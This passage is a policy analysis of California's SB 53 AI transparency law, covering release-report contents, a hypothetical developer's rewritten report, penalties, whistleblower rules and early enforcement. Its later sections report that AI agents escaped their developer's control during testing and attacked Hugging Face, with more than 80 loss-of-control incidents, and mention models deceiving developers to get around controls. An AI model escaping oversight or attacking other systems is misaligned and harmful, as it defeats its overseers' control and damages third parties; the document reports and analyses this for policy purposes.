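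- escape from the control of its developer or user

For each, the developer would say whether anyone tested the model and, if so, who did it, how long they spent and what they concluded, though "not tested" would be a complete and lawful answer.

This is a much lighter duty than a safety framework, because the company only has to report what it has already done. Tamarack would not need to hire anyone. The statement would also bring the basic report closer to the explanation of risk management that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected.

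Developers should have to include the conclusions they drew from their tests. If they reported only whether they had tested, readers could identify the companies that never did, but couldn't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one, which is the distinction that matters most.

#### Why a score is not enough

A release report should contain more than test scores, because scores alone are easy to misread. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a test in which models solve problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used a version where the model picked one correct answer from a list. Its o3 model and its older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored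 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement.

A release report should also give readers something to compare each score with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

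STREAM deals with this by asking developers to say which scores would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. In one of its examples, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory skills. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert ability. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. The developer then has to test further. A small company could not explain all of this in a basic report, but it could give the testers' conclusion in a sentence and link to any details it has published.

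Two other facts from STREAM are worth including because they take only a few words: whether the testers examined the released version, and whether the safeguards were on. A model may refuse every dangerous request in a test because its developer trained it to refuse. If the weights are public, a user can train the refusals away, so a test with the safeguards on is weak evidence of what a determined user could do with the model.

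#### Who did the testing

Readers will trust a statement more if an outsider ran the tests and readers know the terms of the testing. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to publish. Time and access matter because testers can examine a model much more thoroughly in a month with the weights than in an afternoon with a restricted version.

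Naming the tester also lets readers check the claim. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks before release, has published some of its reports independently of the developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a company falsely claimed that such an organisation had cleared its model, the organisation could publicly deny it. Tests by a company's own staff are much harder to verify. SB 53's rule against misleading statements would cover invented tests, but smaller developers would face no civil penalty for breaking it.

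#### Objections to the statement

A duty to report conclusions could discourage testing. Suppose Tamarack suspects that its model is good at biology. If it tests the model and finds a danger, it has to say so publicly, but if it doesn't test, it can write "not tested" and release the model anyway. Some companies would choose not to test. Customers might then avoid the model, and journalists might ask why nobody tested it, but neither would worry a company that gives its model away. Only a duty to test would fully solve this, and the lower tier has none. The basic report as it stands is no better, though, because a company can already release a model without testing it and doesn't have to admit that.

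Bommasani and colleagues also say that people may interpret tests before release as assurances of safety. Stating in the report how long the tests took and what nobody tested should reduce this problem, though probably not for readers who skim.

The statement could also raise a First Amendment problem, because it mixes fact and opinion. Whether a test took place is a fact. The testers' conclusion is an opinion, but it is a fact that they reached it. A court might accept this distinction, or it might decide that the state was forcing the company to publish an opinion about its own product. If a court decided the latter, the law could instead require the company to report only whether tests took place, who ran them and whether the results are public.

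### The case for keeping the list short

For every line added to the report, a small company has to find the answer, have a lawyer check that it isn't misleading, and repeat the work for each substantially modified version. Since smaller developers face no civil penalty for publishing nothing, a list that looks like a lot of work may produce fewer reports than one that takes ten minutes.

Long lists also tend to produce unnecessary text. If 50 developers each wrote 200 words about their models' intended uses, the reports would contain 10,000 words about writing, research and programming. Readers would then have more trouble finding the one sentence in which a company admitted that it had not tested its model.

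Secrecy is a weaker objection to the items discussed here, because none of them requires a company to publish its methods or the details of a dangerous result. Where a company has good reason to withhold details, STREAM offers a useful compromise in which the company shares them with an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, and that organisation confirms in the report that it has seen them. A small company about to release its first model might find this too much to arrange, but it could use the Act's redaction rules instead.

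One document with all seven items and five more would still satisfy California, New York and Illinois, so businesses would be only partly right to object that a longer Californian list would end the convenient match with the other two states.

These arguments are strong reasons not to copy the European form and fairly strong reasons not to add known limits. They are much weaker against including a compute band, the name of the base model, the status of the weights and an address for reporting flaws, which together take four or five lines. The safety statement takes more work and is harder to word, but it is the only proposed item that would show whether anyone has looked for the dangers the Act is meant to address.

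### Tamarack's report, rewritten

Here is the report again with those five additions. It assumes that Tamarack did some testing, and that it hired an invented firm called Kestrel Biosecurity:

> **Tamarack 2: Transparency Report**
>
> **Website:** (link to Tamarack AI's home page)
>
> **Contact:** the form on the home page; for safety and security flaws, (a staffed email address), with a reply within five working days. Tamarack permits good-faith safety testing.
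>
> **Release date:** 12 May 2026
>
> **Languages:** English, Spanish and Mandarin
>
> **Output:** text
>
> **Intended uses:** general assistance with writing, research and programming
>
> **Restrictions:** no unlawful use; no users under 18; no training of rival models on its outputs
>
> **Training compute:** between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations, all used by Tamarack AI
>
> **Built from:** no other model, and no substantial training on another model's outputs
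>
> **Weights:** anyone can download them; file fingerprint (code)
>
> **Weapons tests:** Kestrel Biosecurity, an outside firm that Tamarack paid, tested the released weights for three weeks with the safeguards removed. It concluded that the model gave novices little help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine offers. Nobody tested for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
>
> **Cyberattack and crime tests:** two Tamarack engineers tested the released weights for four days. The model broke into 3 of 20 practice networks without help. They concluded that it could attack poorly defended systems. Nobody tested for other serious crimes.
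>
> **Loss-of-control tests:** none

This version is about 200 words. An employee could write it in a morning, not counting checking the wording with Kestrel. SB 53 would let Tamarack publish it today.

The water companies' official now knows that the model can attack weak networks and that Tamarack cannot recall it, so there is no point in waiting for the company to act. The researcher has an address, permission to test, and evidence that nobody has checked whether the model would evade control. Since the weights are public, she can run that test herself. A legislator can count Tamarack among the developers with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and can see that an outside firm checked one danger thoroughly while others went unexamined. The hospital gains less, because it learns that anyone can study the model for weaknesses but must still test for itself how well the model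 summarises patients' records.

None of them can tell from the report why Tamarack thought breaking into 3 of 20 networks was acceptable, or whether it would have held back a model that broke into 10. The company may never have decided on a limit. A safety framework would have required it to describe, before testing began, how it sets one.

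## Whether the reports are published and can be trusted

Tamarack's longer report would help people only if the company published it and told the truth in it. SB 53 enforces both duties with a substantial fine for large developers, but for smaller ones it relies mostly on their goodwill and employees.

### Who can be fined

Legal summaries disagree about who faces the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and the Future of Privacy Forum mention the penalty without limiting it to large developers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes it as applying only to large developers.

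National Law Review is right. In AGORA's copy of the Act, section 22757.15 begins "A large frontier developer that" and then lists four kinds of violation:

- failing to publish or send a document that the Act requires
- making a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own safety framework

The Act's penalty clause covers only a "large frontier developer", which the Legislature defined separately from "frontier developer". Some lawyers assume that the penalty applies to every frontier developer, perhaps because the ban on false statements and the duty to report incidents both do. The Act's general instruction to construe it liberally can't extend the penalty to smaller developers.

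The penalty depends on how severe the violation is. The maximum equals 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million line and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. The Act does not define a single violation, so the total could be much higher if a court counted a report published 30 days late as 30 violations instead of one.

Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty, so a customer or rival company that catches a developer breaking its framework can complain to the state but cannot collect the penalty.

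### When a smaller developer publishes nothing

If Tamarack posted its weights without a report, it would break the law, but SB 53 would impose no fine. The state might still have a remedy under an older statute, California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. These can include violations of other statutes, and SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law.

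The Attorney General could therefore ask a court to order Tamarack to publish its report. He could also seek a penalty, but for a single missing report it would matter far less than the order, because the maximum is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Tamarack could reasonably argue that the Legislature chose to spare smaller developers a penalty and that the state should not use a different law to get around that choice. The state could reply that SB 53 still requires smaller developers to publish and only leaves them out of one penalty clause. The state's argument seems stronger, at least if it is seeking an order to publish.

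Private groups have also begun to use the Unfair Competition Law, though against much bigger companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups want a court to stop what they describe as unlawful AI development. Under this law, private plaintiffs must generally show that they lost money or property, which would be difficult for someone whose only complaint was that Tamarack had not published a list of supported languages.

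Enforcement depends on someone noticing violations. An official who finds a powerful model with no report does not know whether its developer broke the law or used too little compute to be covered. The developer's employees know, so whistleblower protection may matter more in the lower tier than any penalty.

### What counts as a false statement

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban covers statements made anywhere, including in a release report, a blog post or an interview. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

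A developer escapes liability if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. It needs both. Suppose Tamarack announces that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and this turns out to be wrong:

| What Tamarack knew | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel, its outside tester, spent three weeks on the question and found little help, but missed a technique that someone discovered later | Yes | Yes | The exception applies |
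| The chief executive sincerely believed it, but nobody had tested the model | Yes | Probably not | A violation |
| A test had shown that the model could help, and the company hid the result | No | No | A violation |

Tamarack would owe no SB 53 penalty even in the last case, because it is a smaller developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the exception among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The change is sensible because testing for dangerous abilities is very uncertain, and a company that risked a fine for every honest mistake would publish as little as it could.

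The ban is narrower than it appears, because only very large disasters count as catastrophic risks. If a company lied about how often its model had broken into small websites, it could argue that the lie was not about catastrophic risk. The state might answer that small break-ins are evidence of how well the company would prevent a large one.

The exception also applies only to statements. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework and skips a safeguard could have a defence against a charge of lying about compliance, but not against a separate charge of failing to comply.

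### What whistleblower protection adds

Anyone can compare a release report with the company's safety framework, but only someone inside the company is likely to know that it cut a three-week test to three days. SB 53 bars every frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

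The protection applies when the employee tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in the same protected group who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not when the employee tells a journalist.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The two engineers who tested Tamarack 2 for cyberattacks would probably qualify, but a colleague who worked only on the model's Spanish would not. A small laboratory that tests nothing might have no covered employees, so the new protection could be weakest at the companies that know least about their models. An older California law still protects other employees who report violations to the government. The Act does not cover contractors, because the September 2025 amendments removed them, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists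 them as protected.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the Act makes such cases easier to win than most. If the employee shows that the report more likely than not contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. A court can also order temporary relief before trial, taking into account whether the case would discourage other employees from speaking up.

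Large developers must give monthly updates to anyone who uses their anonymous internal channel. They must also tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. Tamarack does not need such a channel, contrary to the summary in National Law Review, but its covered employees have the same rights to go to the Attorney General and to sue.

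From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed.

### What companies have published since January

No official collection of release reports exists, so anyone checking for missing reports has to search developers' websites and work out which models the Act covers.

The record is clearest for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have written a framework for the Act, and their system cards, such as those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, contain far more than the basic report requires.

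OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework almost five months after the duty to have a framework began. It already had another framework, the Preparedness Framework, so anyone checking a release from February has to know which document bound the company at the time.

Nobody can give a reliable compliance rate for the lower tier, because outsiders cannot confidently name a single company in it. A model card from a small laboratory would not show whether the laboratory belongs to the tier, since the card might be a release report under the Act or an ordinary card for a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

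#### What the law changed

Most of these documents have earlier versions that no law required. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all published some kind of safety framework before 2026, and system cards were already common. A company having both today is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 caused it to write them.

The evidence is better for the law's effect on timing and legal force. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish a model card until August. A large developer that did this with a frontier model today, or broke its own framework, would risk a fine.

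Even the documents written for the new rules have more than one cause. OpenAI wrote its framework to match both California's SB 53 and European requirements, so it might have produced something similar without the California law.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough baseline from just before the Act took effect. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each, of what they disclose about their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

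Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time. The scores still show that voluntary disclosure was uneven and did not reliably improve from year to year.

The index is a poor test of compliance with SB 53. It gives a lot of weight to matters that the Act's release report does not cover, such as training data and the effects of a model after release, so a company could comply fully and still score badly. Higher scores next time would not prove that the Act had worked, either, because European rules and customers' demands could also raise them.

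### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under the Act came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to Fortune (2026), the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

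The group argued that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the model did not meet the framework's conditions for those safeguards.

But OpenAI also admitted to Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it released with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

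The watchdog has a point. If a company can wait to explain an unclear rule until the rule becomes inconvenient, the rule does not bind it very tightly. But OpenAI may be giving an honest account of what its ambiguous sentence meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, which are not contracts, but a court might find the comparison persuasive.

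To win a penalty for this release, the state would have to prove several things:

- that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model, which depends on a compute figure OpenAI does not have to publish
- that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under the Act in February
- that the framework required the safeguards
- that OpenAI did not apply them

The admitted ambiguity would help OpenAI on the third point. It could also reduce the fine, since the amount depends on severity.

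The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It sued OpenAI nine months later, but the case centered on a different incident.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 30 September, his office subpoenaed OpenAI for information. It also said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

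California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

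The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or many people. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, not SB 53's $1 million. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each entity, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement or person misled. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which could cost the company far more.

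One reason to use the older laws is that SB 53 is poorly suited to the attack. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act did not cover it and that Senator Wiener called this a mistake. The attack did not kill or injure anyone or cause a catastrophe, so most of the Act's categories of critical safety incident do not apply.

The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The state could argue that the agents did this, but it would also have to show that their behavior revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Legislature made such cases harder to cover in September 2025, when it limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

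#### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, about a third at most. No release report contained the higher number.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. The incidents were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. OpenAI may not have broken any disclosure rule by keeping them private, because release reports cover models that a company deploys, and SB 53's incident reports go to the state in confidence.

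OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has engaged constructively with the state, as KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported. But in its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. It also accuses the company of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, which, if true, would make whistleblower protection less useful.

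### Whether disclosure without verification is worth much

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this problem a year earlier. The advocacy group argued that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It expected the state to act only in fairly egregious cases. The first large case fits that description, since it followed an attack by about 700 agents on another company.

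The group also objected that SB 53 lets a company promise almost nothing, and lets it drop a promise by publishing a new policy. Its paper quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". If a company's framework promises safeguards at a given level of risk, SB 53 requires the company to apply them, so the group slightly overstates its case when it argues that nothing in the law requires a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. But the group is right about companies whose frameworks make no such promise, and about every smaller developer.

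Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues more broadly that disclosure disciplines companies only when the law combines it with enforcement and performance standards. Financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, for example, and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure does not solve a problem by itself, but not that it achieves nothing, because nobody can observe how the same markets would have behaved without it.

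More checking would not necessarily add to the paperwork that Reason Foundation fears will bury useful information. An auditor can confirm an important claim so that thousands of readers don't have to guess whether it is true, rather than adding another ten pages of unchecked claims. Illinois will test this when its audits begin in 2028.

Supporters usually reply to the critics that published commitments become enforceable and give lawmakers evidence for better laws. The OpenAI case partly supports the claim about enforceability, because the state is using the company's own assurances against it, which it could not do if the company had said nothing. But the Unfair Competition Law applied to such assurances, including voluntary ones, long before SB 53. SB 53 stops large developers from avoiding the legal risk by staying silent, and it makes breaking a framework a violation even if the company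 never claimed to have followed it.

The second half is the main argument of the November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and her co-authors. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may fix bad rules in place, while those who wait leave the public exposed. Their solution is for companies to disclose evidence and for government bodies to verify it. (Two of the writers have since taken jobs with interested parties, one at the Office of Emergency Services and one at Anthropic.)

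Verification is the weak part, because SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a laboratory or demand its test records. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The most useful evidence of 2026 also came mostly from outside the Act's release reports. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, outside researchers investigated it, and the state's investigation established that there were more than 80 incidents. That evidence has already influenced the debate. OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

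Most of the evidence SB 53 has produced is still confidential. Even the yearly summary of critical safety incidents, which begins in 2027, may leave out an attack like the one on Hugging Face if the Office of Emergency Services applies the definition of such incidents strictly.
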